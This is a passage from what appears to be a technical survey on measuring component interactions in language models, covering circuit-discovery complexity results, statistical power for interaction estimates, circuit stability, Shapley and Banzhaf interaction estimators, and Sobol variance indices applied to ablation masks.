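One way to reduce the number of runs is to shortlist pairs using a score that takes little compute, then patch only those pairs. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, did this on GPT-2 small and found that the shortlisted pairs had stronger effects than random or low-ranked ones. This result gives some support for the pairs chosen but much less for leaving out the rest. A shortlist built from single-component scores could miss dormant backup heads and so leave out important pairs that include them.

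### What no method can save

If nothing is assumed about the response function f, no algorithm can replace a missing measurement, even when a researcher has measured f on every mask except S*.

1. Define a second function g with g(S*) = f(S*) + c, and g(S) = f(S) for every other S.
2. Then f and g fit all the measurements equally well but differ by c at S*, and c can be any number.

By the same argument, measuring every pair interaction exactly takes a separate joint ablation for each pair. Let S* be the mask that ablates only i and j. Raising f(S*) by c lowers I(i,j) by c and leaves every other pair interaction unchanged. A researcher who has found 10,295 of GPT-2's 10,296 head pairs to be additive therefore can't infer anything about the last pair without a further assumption.

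How much a missing mask matters depends on the quantity being estimated. If the output on that mask changes by c, the Möbius coefficient of the full set, m(N), changes by ±c, so a single missing run leaves it undetermined. A Fourier coefficient changes by only c/2^n in magnitude, because it averages over all masks. If the output has known bounds, c is limited and random sampling can estimate the average well, although it may miss a large effect confined to a few masks.

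Any larger reduction in model runs requires an assumption about f. If GPT-2's heads interact only in pairs, the responses to the 10,441 masks in the first row of the cost table determine all 2 × 10^43 responses. Sparse recovery, covered in the section on Fourier and Möbius transforms, instead assumes that only a few coefficients are large, and it can work with far fewer masks.

### Whether access to the weights helps

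The argument above treats the model as a black box. Even if researchers use the weights to avoid trying all the masks, many natural questions have no efficient general method, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* for multilayer perceptrons with individual neurons as the components.

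| Problem | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons whose patching transfers another input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
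| Check that no ablation of up to k neurons from a set H changes the output | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit with one known breaking point | Polynomial time | Open |

Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the network's size. One can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem or a proposed counterexample in a coNP-complete one. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit means searching all possible inputs. #P-complete problems involve counting the valid answers to an NP problem.

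Interactions are what make the first problem hard. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether a graph contains k points that are all connected to one another (a clique), and turns the graph into a four-layer network:

1. One input neuron switches on a neuron for each point of the graph.
2. Each line of the graph has a neuron that fires only if the neurons for both its endpoints fire, which is an AND gate.
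3. The output neuron fires only if at least k(k − 1)/2 line neurons fire.

The output can stay on with k point neurons and k(k − 1)/2 line neurons only if those k points are all connected to each other. For k = 3, a working circuit of eight neurons (three points, three lines, the input and the output) exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle. An efficient method for finding small circuits would therefore also find cliques efficiently. The network has only four layers, so the difficulty remains even in shallow models.

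The corresponding problem is easy without interactions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the problem of finding the smallest set of input features that fixes a model's decision. For a perceptron, which applies a threshold to a weighted sum of its inputs, taking the most influential inputs first finds this set in polynomial time. For multilayer perceptrons, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

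Finding a circuit close to the smallest size is also intractable in general. For the first four problems in the table, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient algorithms that guarantee a result within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, or within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are allowed to fail occasionally. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can find a circuit, of any size, in which every neuron is needed.

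Finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another takes polynomial time, because each neuron can be examined separately. The robustness check on the set H is manageable for a given input when H is small, but it requires trying the subsets of H, and 20 units again have 2^20 subsets.

The last problem in the table is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works but stops working if one particular known neuron is removed. We can find one by listing the neurons in any order and testing the network with different numbers of them removed from the start of the list. The network works with none removed and fails with all removed, so a binary search can find a point where removing the next neuron makes it fail. This takes about 15 tests for 32,491 components. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of unnecessary components, and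 the neuron identified by the search depends on the order chosen.

### What the hardness results imply for trained networks

Worst-case hardness means any efficient algorithm must fail on some networks. The networks in these proofs encode graph problems, and training may never produce anything like them. The theorems also don't give a running time for any particular model, because they describe how difficulty grows with size.

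Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes small circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is fairly weak, because poor ablation values or too few prompts could produce the same failures even in a network whose smallest circuit is easy to find.

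Practical methods can improve without overcoming worst-case hardness. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning adjusts the masks on all edges together by gradient descent. With 200 IOI prompts and 96.6% of edges removed, its circuit had a KL divergence from the full model of 0.25, compared with 0.92 for ACDC (lower means closer predictions). Edge Pruning also took about a seventh of the time. But neither method shows how far its circuit is from the smallest possible one.

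Known structure can make a hard check easy. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies removing inputs from a model. Checking even one deletion is coNP-complete for systems described by a compact circuit. One example is a digit classifier that reads 16 image blocks with four possible values each, or about 4.3 billion combinations. Because the classifier is a decision tree, Simas could compare its leaves instead of running every combination, but a transformer doesn't come with a comparable list of leaves. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve the classifier's predictions on 510 held-out inputs, while 15 were needed to preserve them on all combinations.

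In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that circuits in small neural networks stay close to the full model over a continuous range of inputs. They use a verifier, software that proves bounds on a network's output over such a range. Their basic algorithm tries removing each component in turn and leaves it out if the verifier shows that the remaining circuit is still close to the full model.

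This one-at-a-time search can stop too early because of interactions. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, three components compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the output is their XOR. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit still works if both are removed but breaks if only one is. The search avoids this problem if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it, which Hadad and colleagues prove for certain combinations of input and patching ranges. Even then, the result is only a circuit with no removable subset, and a smaller one may exist elsewhere in the network.

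Hadad and colleagues put a lower bound on the size of the smallest working circuit by looking for blocking sets, groups of components that can't all be missing from a working circuit. Two redundant components form a blocking set, for example, because at least one has to stay. The smallest collection that includes a member of every known blocking set can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. They searched for blocking sets of up to three components, and in some runs the one-at-a-time search had already found a circuit the same size as this collection, which proves that no smaller working circuit exists.

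So far, these guarantees cover only small image classifiers, with neurons or convolutional filters as components. Certifying that a circuit is robust to input changes took from 3 minutes on TaxiNet, an aircraft-taxiing dataset, to 50 minutes on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The sampling-based search took under a second, but the circuits it found were only slightly smaller, and 53% to 91% of them failed the verifier's check. Hadad and colleagues note that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, so no comparable guarantee exists for circuits in large language models.

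## Sampling error and statistical power when estimating an interaction

The running times above are for 200 prompts per mask. Whether 200 prompts are enough depends on the size of the effect, how much the scores vary between prompts, and how many interactions the researcher tests at once. Estimating an interaction usually takes far more data than estimating the effect of a single removal.

### The error of one estimate

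An interaction of order k is a signed sum of 2^k average scores. Suppose the score on one prompt has standard deviation σ, and each average comes from its own m prompts, so that the errors are independent. Each average then has variance σ²/m. Variances of independent errors add whatever the signs in the sum, so

Var(interaction of order k) = 2^k σ²/m

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true value. The variance is 2σ²/m for the estimate of a single removal effect, 4σ²/m for a pair interaction and 8σ²/m for a triple interaction.

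Now suppose a removal effect has size d and the pair interaction is half as large.

1. The removal effect divided by its standard error is d√m/(√2σ).
2. The interaction divided by its standard error is (d/2)√m/(2σ) = d√m/(4σ).
3. The first ratio is 2√2 times the second, so the interaction needs (2√2)² = 8 times as many prompts to match it.
4. Each prompt needs four runs for the interaction and two for the removal effect, so the interaction needs 16 times as many runs.

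The statistician Andrew Gelman derived the same factor for experiments on people in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). The factors agree because in both cases estimating the interaction divides a fixed number of measurements among four conditions instead of two. Gelman's main effect is an average over two groups, such as men and women, whereas a removal effect is measured in one baseline condition, with the other component intact. Gelman's 2023 follow-up, which has the same title, discusses this baseline definition. If the researcher has already run all four conditions, the baseline effect uses only half the data, and the factor falls from 16 to 8.

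The rule also assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. In Gelman's set-up, an interaction as large as the main effect requires 4 times the sample size, and one twice as large requires the same sample size. When two heads are perfectly redundant, removing either one alone has no effect and the effect of removing both is entirely interaction, so the interaction is easier to detect than the individual effects.

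A study with too small a sample misses real interactions and overestimates the ones it detects. A test's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. At the usual 5% level, 80% power requires a true effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. The interactions that reach significance are overestimated more than threefold on average, because only an overestimate can reach significance. The 10% figure assumes a fixed number of runs. If the researcher fixes the number of prompts instead, the power is still only about 17%.

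### Running every mask on the same prompts

Researchers normally run every mask on the same prompts, which makes the errors strongly dependent. Apart from rounding, a model always gives the same score for a given prompt and mask, so sampling error comes only from the choice of prompts. Researchers can compute the interaction separately on each prompt and average the results. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these per-prompt interactions divided by √m, where m is the number of prompts.

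If the scores under any two masks have correlation ρ across prompts, the variance becomes

Var(interaction of order k) = 2^k σ²(1 − ρ)/m

Prompts that are easy under every mask no longer add noise, because their extra score cancels in the signed sum. With ρ = 0.9, a tenth of the prompts gives the same precision. The factors of 8 and 16 don't change, because the variance of a removal effect shrinks in the same proportion.

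Real correlations are rarely so uniform. Two heads might matter by different amounts on different prompts while the excess harm from removing both, which is the interaction, stays constant. One prompt is then enough to measure it. At the other extreme, a backup head might take over on only one prompt in ten, giving an interaction of 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and detecting it with 80% power takes about 70 prompts. No single prompt has an interaction of 0.1, so it is worth plotting the per-prompt values.

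Vaidyanathan and colleagues give a 95% interval of ±0.073 for denoising L9H9 on 1,000 prompts, which implies a per-prompt standard deviation of about 1.18. If a pair interaction had the same standard deviation, detecting an interaction of 0.1 with 80% power would take about 1,100 prompts.

### Screening thousands of pairs

That calculation is for one pair chosen in advance. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and if none of them interacted, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 515 false positives. Every interaction estimate uses the same intact run, and each single-head ablation is used in 143 of them. This sharing doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them cluster. A chance error in one head's removal effect shifts all 143 of its interaction estimates in the same direction, which can make the head appear to interact with many others.

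The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% however the tests depend on each other. For 10,296 pairs, the cut-off rises from 1.96 standard errors to about 4.6. An interaction then needs to be 5.4 standard errors from zero for 80% power, which takes 3.7 times as many prompts as a single test, or about 4,100 in the example above. At the speed assumed in the cost table, measuring all pairs would take about 35 hours and cost $70 instead of $3.

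The cut-off grows slowly with the number of tests. For the 528 million pairs of edges, it is about 6.5 standard errors, so running 51,000 times as many tests requires less than twice as many prompts per test. The compute required still depends mainly on the number of masks.

Bonferroni is strict for a shortlist that can tolerate some errors. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the selected pairs, although the usual guarantee requires conditions on the dependence between tests. If 100 pairs qualify at the 5% setting, the cut-off is about 3.5 standard errors. A researcher can also select pairs on one half of the prompts and estimate their interactions on the other half, which removes the exaggeration caused by selecting and estimating on the same data.

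Testing whether an interaction differs from zero cannot establish that it matters. Hardly any interaction in a trained network is exactly zero, so with enough prompts nearly all 10,296 pairs would pass. It is more informative to set the smallest size of interest beforehand, such as 0.1 in logit difference, and report which intervals lie beyond it.

### Rounding error

Low-precision arithmetic adds error unrelated to the choice of prompts. The common bfloat16 format keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Rounding a logit of about 20 can therefore change it by up to 0.0625. A pair interaction in logit difference combines eight logits, two from each of four runs, and their combined rounding error has a standard deviation of about 0.1. On a single prompt, this is as large as the interaction in the example.

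Averaging over prompts reduces rounding error that behaves like random noise, but some rounding error is systematic. Where the residual stream has a value of 8, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so a head that adds 0.01 leaves the value unchanged, and removing it appears to have no effect at that coordinate. Running in 32-bit precision makes both kinds of error negligible for most purposes. A researcher can check the noise floor by rerunning the same mask with a different batch size, which often changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

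The choice of score also matters. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some token probabilities became exactly zero even in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, which made the KL divergence infinite for models such as Pythia-160M. They used differences in logits or probabilities instead.

### How much scores and circuits vary in practice

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of single edges vary between prompts. They ran the exact patch for every edge of GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time, on the indirect object identification (IOI) and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect from a gradient instead of running the patch, the standard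 deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging handles this variation across prompts fairly well, although Méloux and colleagues call it a fundamental instability. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. Circuits are less stable because each edge is either kept or dropped at a cut-off, so a small sampling error can change whether an edge near the cut-off is included.

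To measure this fragility, they searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. They repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples (datasets drawn with replacement from the original prompts), on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The last column gives the share of inputs on which the bootstrap circuits' output differed from the full model's.

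| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 11% |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 21% |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 8% |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 80% |

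Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the circuit for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this threshold, and it has a single edge. The IOI circuit in Llama-3.2-1B has about seven edges, so an overlap of 0.39 means roughly three of them changed. It also disagrees with the full model on two thirds of inputs. These results are therefore weak evidence about how stable a larger, faithful circuit would be.

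The gap between the first two columns is also odd, because two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new datasets of the same size. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error fell from 66% to 15% on the new datasets, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the resampling.

Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, seven combinations of gradient method, averaging rule and ablation type gave IOI circuits whose overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.07 to 1. When Méloux and colleagues varied everything at once on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, the 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, but just 94 edges appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. Using more prompts cannot remove differences that come from the settings. The section on whether a circuit is the only one covers the differences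 that remain with unlimited data.

Wu and colleagues traced part of the variation to the gradient method. EAP-IG gives every step between the two inputs the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moved. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts each from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four GPT-2 and Pythia models. The circuits overlapped at least about as much with CEAP as with EAP-IG, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

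A better estimator didn't remove the differences between circuits for different prompt templates. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The split was less extreme in a transformer trained on code. With circuits containing about 5.2% of edges, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 on one task and 0.39 on another, compared with about 0.03 for random circuits of that size.

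Template differences make the usual standard error too small if the researcher wants to generalise to new wordings. Let τ be the standard deviation between templates and s the standard deviation within a template. With T templates and n prompts from each, the variance of the average is

τ²/T + s²/(Tn)

Adding more prompts per template shrinks only the second term. If τ = s = 1, the standard error for 1,000 prompts spread over 14 templates is 0.27, but a formula that treats the prompts as independent gives 0.045. Bootstrapping whole templates instead of single prompts would show the difference.

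Normalising each prompt separately can itself add variation. Wu and colleagues studied a score that divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect on the same prompt. When the full model's effect was near zero, the score could differ from its ideal value of 1 by 20 or more, even though the circuit's output was close to the model's. They recommend summing over prompts before dividing, which would also suit interactions reported as a share of the total effect.

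Both studies examined single-edge scores, so they give no direct figures for interactions. The variance formula implies that pair interactions should be less stable than single effects unless they are unusually large or uniform across prompts.

### Estimating many interactions from the same masks

We can also sample B masks from all 2^n and use every run to estimate every interaction, instead of using a separate set of masks for each interaction as we have so far. This usually estimates an average of the interaction over the states of the other components. The Banzhaf interaction weights all these states equally, while the Shapley interaction uses weights that depend on how many components are intact. For a pair, the Banzhaf interaction is four times the Fourier coefficient.

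The simplest estimator multiplies each response by +1 or −1, according to the states of the two components, and averages the results. For a Banzhaf pair interaction, its standard error is about 4r/√B, where r is the root-mean-square response and B is the number of masks. The error depends on the size of the whole response, so it stays this large even when the interaction is small. With 10,441 masks it is 0.04r. The same number of masks would measure every pair of GPT-2's heads in the intact model with no mask-sampling error. Sampling is therefore worthwhile only if it is more efficient than this or if the goal is to estimate the average over states.

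SHAP-IQ generalises the signed average to interactions of any order. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, prove that for Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 its variance is at most proportional to

(largest response)² × n^(k−1)/B

For 144 heads, the bound for triples is 144 times the bound for pairs with the same number of masks.

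KernelSHAP-IQ fits a weighted regression containing every interaction up to a chosen order. Fitting the terms jointly prevents large single effects from distorting the pair estimates, but the regression needs at least as many masks as terms. Covering all heads and pairs of heads in GPT-2 small takes at least 10,441 masks.

Proxy methods fit a flexible model, usually an ensemble of decision trees, to the sampled responses and calculate the interactions of the fitted trees. ProxySPEX (described in a later section) does this through Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX needs few masks, but any misfit between the trees and the real response remains as bias. Thies and colleagues' ProxySHAP corrects for this bias by applying the SHAP-IQ average to the difference between the real response and the trees' prediction. The noise then depends on the size of the misfit rather than the size of the whole response.

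Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, reduce the noise by choosing the masks carefully. They arrange them so that every pair of components appears equally often in each of its four states, and they run each mask together with its complement, in which every kept component is ablated and vice versa. Switching to the complement reverses the sign of every odd-order Fourier term but leaves the sign used for a pair unchanged. All single effects and third-order terms therefore cancel exactly from the pair estimates. The expected squared error of a pair's Fourier coefficient is at most

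2V/(B − 6)

where V is the sum of the squared coefficients that can still interfere, such as those of pairs sharing no component with the target. For 144 heads the smallest possible design has 512 masks. The complements tell the researcher nothing new about the even-order terms, which is why the bound has a 2 where independent sampling would have about 1. CUBE therefore beats the simple average when the cancelled terms make up more than about half of the squared response, as they often will if single effects dominate.

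The same symmetry explains why complements help with single scores. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) prove that Shapley values depend only on the part of the response that changes sign when each mask is replaced by its complement. On a health dataset with 79 features and 5,864 masks, a regression restricted to that part had about 1/800 of the squared error of the signed average. Banzhaf pair interactions depend on the part that stays the same, so an estimator designed for either quantity can discard the part required for the other.

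| Estimator | How it uses the masks | Small budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP-IQ | Signed, weighted average | Noisy | Improves slowly |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Joint regression | Too few masks for its terms | Accurate |
| ProxySPEX | Tree model only | Accurate | Limited by bias |
| ProxySHAP | Tree model, with optional correction | Best in its authors' tests | Best in its authors' tests |
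| CUBE | Balanced signed average | Often behind ProxySPEX | Behind joint regression |

The ProxySHAP entries come from 54 datasets of tabular, image, text and graph inputs. Thies and colleagues report that its errors on these datasets were often orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier methods. Many of the tabular models were tree ensembles, which favours a tree proxy, but ProxySHAP was also more accurate than earlier methods on neural networks.

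Kim and colleagues tested CUBE on tree ensembles and small neural networks with 8 to 14 input features. CUBE generally beat SHAP-IQ, but ProxySPEX was ahead at several small budgets. At the largest budget, a joint regression for Banzhaf interactions had the lowest error in every case. That budget covered half of all possible masks for the 8- and 11-feature datasets, which would be infeasible with 144 heads. Kim and colleagues did not test ProxySHAP.

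They also show that average error can hide mistakes about the sign. In one constructed example with 64 masks, interference from a single strong pair reversed the sign of the target interaction in 1 design out of 58. When they spread the same interference over 45 weak pairs, the average squared error was identical but the sign never reversed. A researcher who uses the sign to infer redundancy or synergy should therefore repeat the estimate with several independent sets of masks.

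All these comparisons concern input features, mostly for one input at a time, so the response to each mask has no prompt-sampling error. Averaging over prompts would add the errors described earlier. For larger problems, Thies and colleagues recommend ProxySHAP's correction only when B far exceeds n^(k−1), which meant more than 10,000 masks for medium-sized problems in their experiments. GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so a researcher who can run about that many masks could instead ablate every pair directly.

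## Measuring total interaction with variance shares (Sobol indices)

Engineers and physicists faced the same problem decades ago in computer simulations, whose many uncertain inputs affect the output jointly. Researchers in the field that developed to study it, global sensitivity analysis, often start by asking how much of the variation in the output comes from each input alone and how much comes from interactions of any kind. This is a coarser question than which pairs interact. The standard measures are the Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. In a neural network, the uncertain inputs can be the entries of a mask.

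### Splitting the variance

Suppose an experimenter keeps each component with probability p, independently of the others. Let X_i be 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The response f then varies at random from mask to mask. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition, which Hoyt and Owen (2020), in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*, trace back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, writes f as a sum of terms, one for each set of components:

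1. The constant term is the average response over all masks, f_∅ = E[f].
2. The term for one component is f_i = E[f | X_i] − f_∅, the shift in the average response once the state of i is known.
3. The term for a pair is f_ij = E[f | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f_∅.
4. For a larger set, take the average response given the states of all its members and subtract the terms of all its smaller subsets.

Because the states are independent, each term averages to zero over the states of any one of its members. Two different terms differ in at least one member, so their product also averages to zero. The terms are therefore uncorrelated and their variances add:

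Var(f) = Σ over non-empty sets K of V_K

where V_K is the variance of the term for K. If p = ½, V_K is the square of the Fourier coefficient F(K).

The first-order index S_i is the share of the variance that component i accounts for alone. The total index T_i adds every interaction that i takes part in:

S_i = V_i / Var(f)

T_i = Σ over sets K containing i of V_K / Var(f)

The difference T_i − S_i measures how much component i interacts. For on/off masks it has a simple meaning. Let D_i be the gain from restoring component i while the others stay as the mask left them. Then

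S_i × Var(f) = p(1 − p) × (mean of D_i)²

T_i × Var(f) = p(1 − p) × mean of D_i²

(T_i − S_i) × Var(f) = p(1 − p) × variance of D_i

So the difference is zero exactly when restoring the component has the same effect whatever else is present.

In the two-component OR model with p = ½, the gain D_1 from restoring component 1 is 1 if component 2 is missing and 0 otherwise. D_1 therefore has mean ½, mean square ½ and variance ¼. The response has variance 3/16, so S_1 = 1/3 and T_1 = 2/3. Component 2 has the same indices, so the two main effects account for two thirds of the variance and the interaction accounts for the other third.

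The AND model has the same shares at p = ½. Variance shares are computed from squared effects, so they lose the sign that distinguishes redundant components from components in series. The indices also don't identify which other components a given component interacts with. If a model's output is the sum of two OR gates, one for components 1 and 2 and one for 3 and 4, pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 instead leaves every S_i and T_i unchanged.

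Finding which components interact with each other requires a measure for each pair. One option, which *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) describes, is superset importance, the total variance of all terms that include both i and j. For masks, it equals p²(1 − p)² times the mean square of the pair's excess joint gain over the states of the other components. Squaring prevents positive and negative gains from canceling. In the earlier model that outputs 1 if at least two of three components are intact, for example, the pair's average interaction is 0, but its superset importance is a quarter of the variance.

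### The sampling scheme and its cost

Estimating the indices doesn't require all 2^n masks. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) describes the usual scheme, which Andrea Saltelli developed from Sobol's scheme. Here N is the number of masks in a list, not the set of all components.

1. Draw two lists, A and B, of N random masks each, and run all of them.
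2. For each component i, copy list A but take the state of i from list B. Run this list, C(i), as well.
3. Compare the responses:

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ over j of [f(A_j) − f(C_j(i))]² / Var(f)

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) Σ over j of [f(B_j) − f(C_j(i))]² / Var(f)

The masks A_j and C_j(i) can differ only in component i, so comparing their responses measures how much variation remains when every other component is fixed. B_j and C_j(i) share only the state of i, so comparing their responses measures how much remains when only i is fixed.

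Estimating all the first-order and total indices takes N(n + 2) runs. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads and N = 1,000, that is 146,000 masks, or about 24 hours and $47 at the speed assumed in the cost table. With on/off masks and p = ½, about half the masks in each list C(i) are identical to masks in list A, so the experimenter can skip them and run about 74,000.

Ablating every head and every pair of heads in the intact model takes only 10,441 masks, fewer than the Sobol indices need. But the Sobol indices cover interactions of every order, and the number of masks they need grows in proportion to n. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, they need 32.5 million masks, while ablating all pairs takes 528 million.

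A thousand masks per list give much better estimates of the total indices than of the first-order ones. The estimate of T_i averages squared differences that are small whenever T_i is small, so its error shrinks with the index. The error of S_i stays near 1/√N, or about 0.03, however small the index is. The first-order shares of 144 heads can't add up to more than 1, so they average at most 0.007, and most would be smaller than the error. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that the usual estimators can give a first-order index larger than the total index. Its symmetric scheme prevents this but takes 2N(n + 1) runs, or 290,000 for the heads.

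For on/off masks, a better way to get S_i is from the mean of D_i, which is the average response with component i kept minus the average with it ablated. An experimenter can compute both averages from any collection of independent random masks, so every run contributes to the estimate for every component.

### Screening, groups and mean dimension

When the full scheme takes too many runs, researchers often use a screening design that Max Morris published in 1991. The experimenter starts from a random mask, switches one component at a time until each has changed once, then repeats this from new starting points. Each sequence yields one value of D_i per component. A large mean across sequences indicates an important component, and a large standard deviation indicates interaction, since an on/off component has no curvature of its own that could produce the spread. Twenty sequences for 144 heads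 take 2,900 runs.

Twenty values per component are enough to find common interactions but not rare ones. Suppose a backup head matters only when all three name movers are ablated. With p = ½, an eighth of masks ablate all three, and twenty sequences have a 93% chance of including at least one such mask. With p = 0.9, only one mask in a thousand does, and the chance falls to 2%.

The experimenter can reduce n by grouping heads. If the 12 heads of each layer are treated as one input and their states are swapped between lists together, the scheme takes 14,000 runs instead of 146,000. A group's closed index is the combined variance share of all sets of heads that lie entirely inside the group, and its total index is the combined share of all sets that include at least one of its heads. The difference is the share due to interactions between the group and the rest of the model. The closed index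 doesn't separate interactions within a layer from the effects of its individual heads.

A single number can also summarise the whole function. The mean dimension weights the size of each set by its share of the variance:

mean dimension = Σ over sets K of |K| V_K / Var(f) = Σ over i of T_i

The second form holds because a set of k components contributes to k total indices. The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and n for a pure n-way interaction. It is one way to define a function's effective dimension, the number of inputs that matter jointly. Estimating it requires only the total indices, which take N(n + 1) runs. Hoyt and Owen found that reusing runs can make the estimate worse, because one unusual response then distorts many indices. Drawing new masks for every index was more efficient for some functions, even though it takes 2Nn runs.

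### The amount of interaction depends on how the masks are drawn

The OR model's output fails only when both components are missing. If we keep each component with probability 0.9 instead of ½, this happens in 1% of masks, so the response has variance 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Restoring component 1 helps only if component 2 is missing, so the mean of D_1 is 0.1 and V_1 = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009. Each first-order share falls to 1/11, and the interaction share rises to 9/11. In the AND model, the same change brings the interaction share close to zero.

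| Model | Keep probability | First-order share, each | Interaction share | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| OR | 0.9 | 1/11 | 9/11 | 1.82 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| AND | 0.9 | 9/19 | 1/19 | 1.05 |

The interaction term has the same variance in both models, 0.0081 when p = 0.9, but its share of the total variance differs because the single effects differ. When most components are intact, restoring one component usually restores the output in the AND model and usually changes nothing in the OR model.

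The effect is larger with more components. Hoyt and Owen give a formula for product functions, under which ten mutually redundant components have a mean dimension of 5.0 when p = ½ and 9.0 when p = 0.9. For ten components in series, the values are 5.0 and 1.5. A statement such as "30% of the variance comes from interactions" therefore describes both the model and the mask distribution, and means little unless the distribution is given.

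The number of words the masks remove also matters in practice. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used total indices to rank the words of film reviews by their importance to a BERT sentiment classifier. They then deleted words in that order and scored how well the classifier still performed, so a lower score means a better ranking. With masks that removed half the words on average, the score was 0.662, worse than the 0.531 from ranking words by deleting them one at a time. The score improved to 0.527 when the masks removed about 5% of the words. Fel and colleagues explain that masks removing half of a review often removed the words that the decision depended on.

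The best keep probability p depends on the purpose. A researcher who plans to prune a few heads should use a p close to 1, because the masked models then resemble the pruned one. Lower values reveal backups more often, but a language model with half its heads ablated may produce nonsense, in which case the indices describe how a broken model's behavior varies.

### When the inputs are dependent

The variance splits into separate shares for individual components and their interactions only if the inputs are independent. An experimenter can choose masks that ablate each head independently, but ablating exactly 20 heads in every mask, for example, makes those choices dependent. Independence is harder to achieve with natural activations because many components become active on the same prompts.

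Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, show that dependence between inputs can make a purely additive function appear to contain an interaction. An example is f = x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. Knowing x₁ also tells us something about x₂, so E[f | x₁] = 1.5x₁, and likewise E[f | x₂] = 1.5x₂. These two terms add up to 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂, so the pair term has to be −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ to bring the total back to f.

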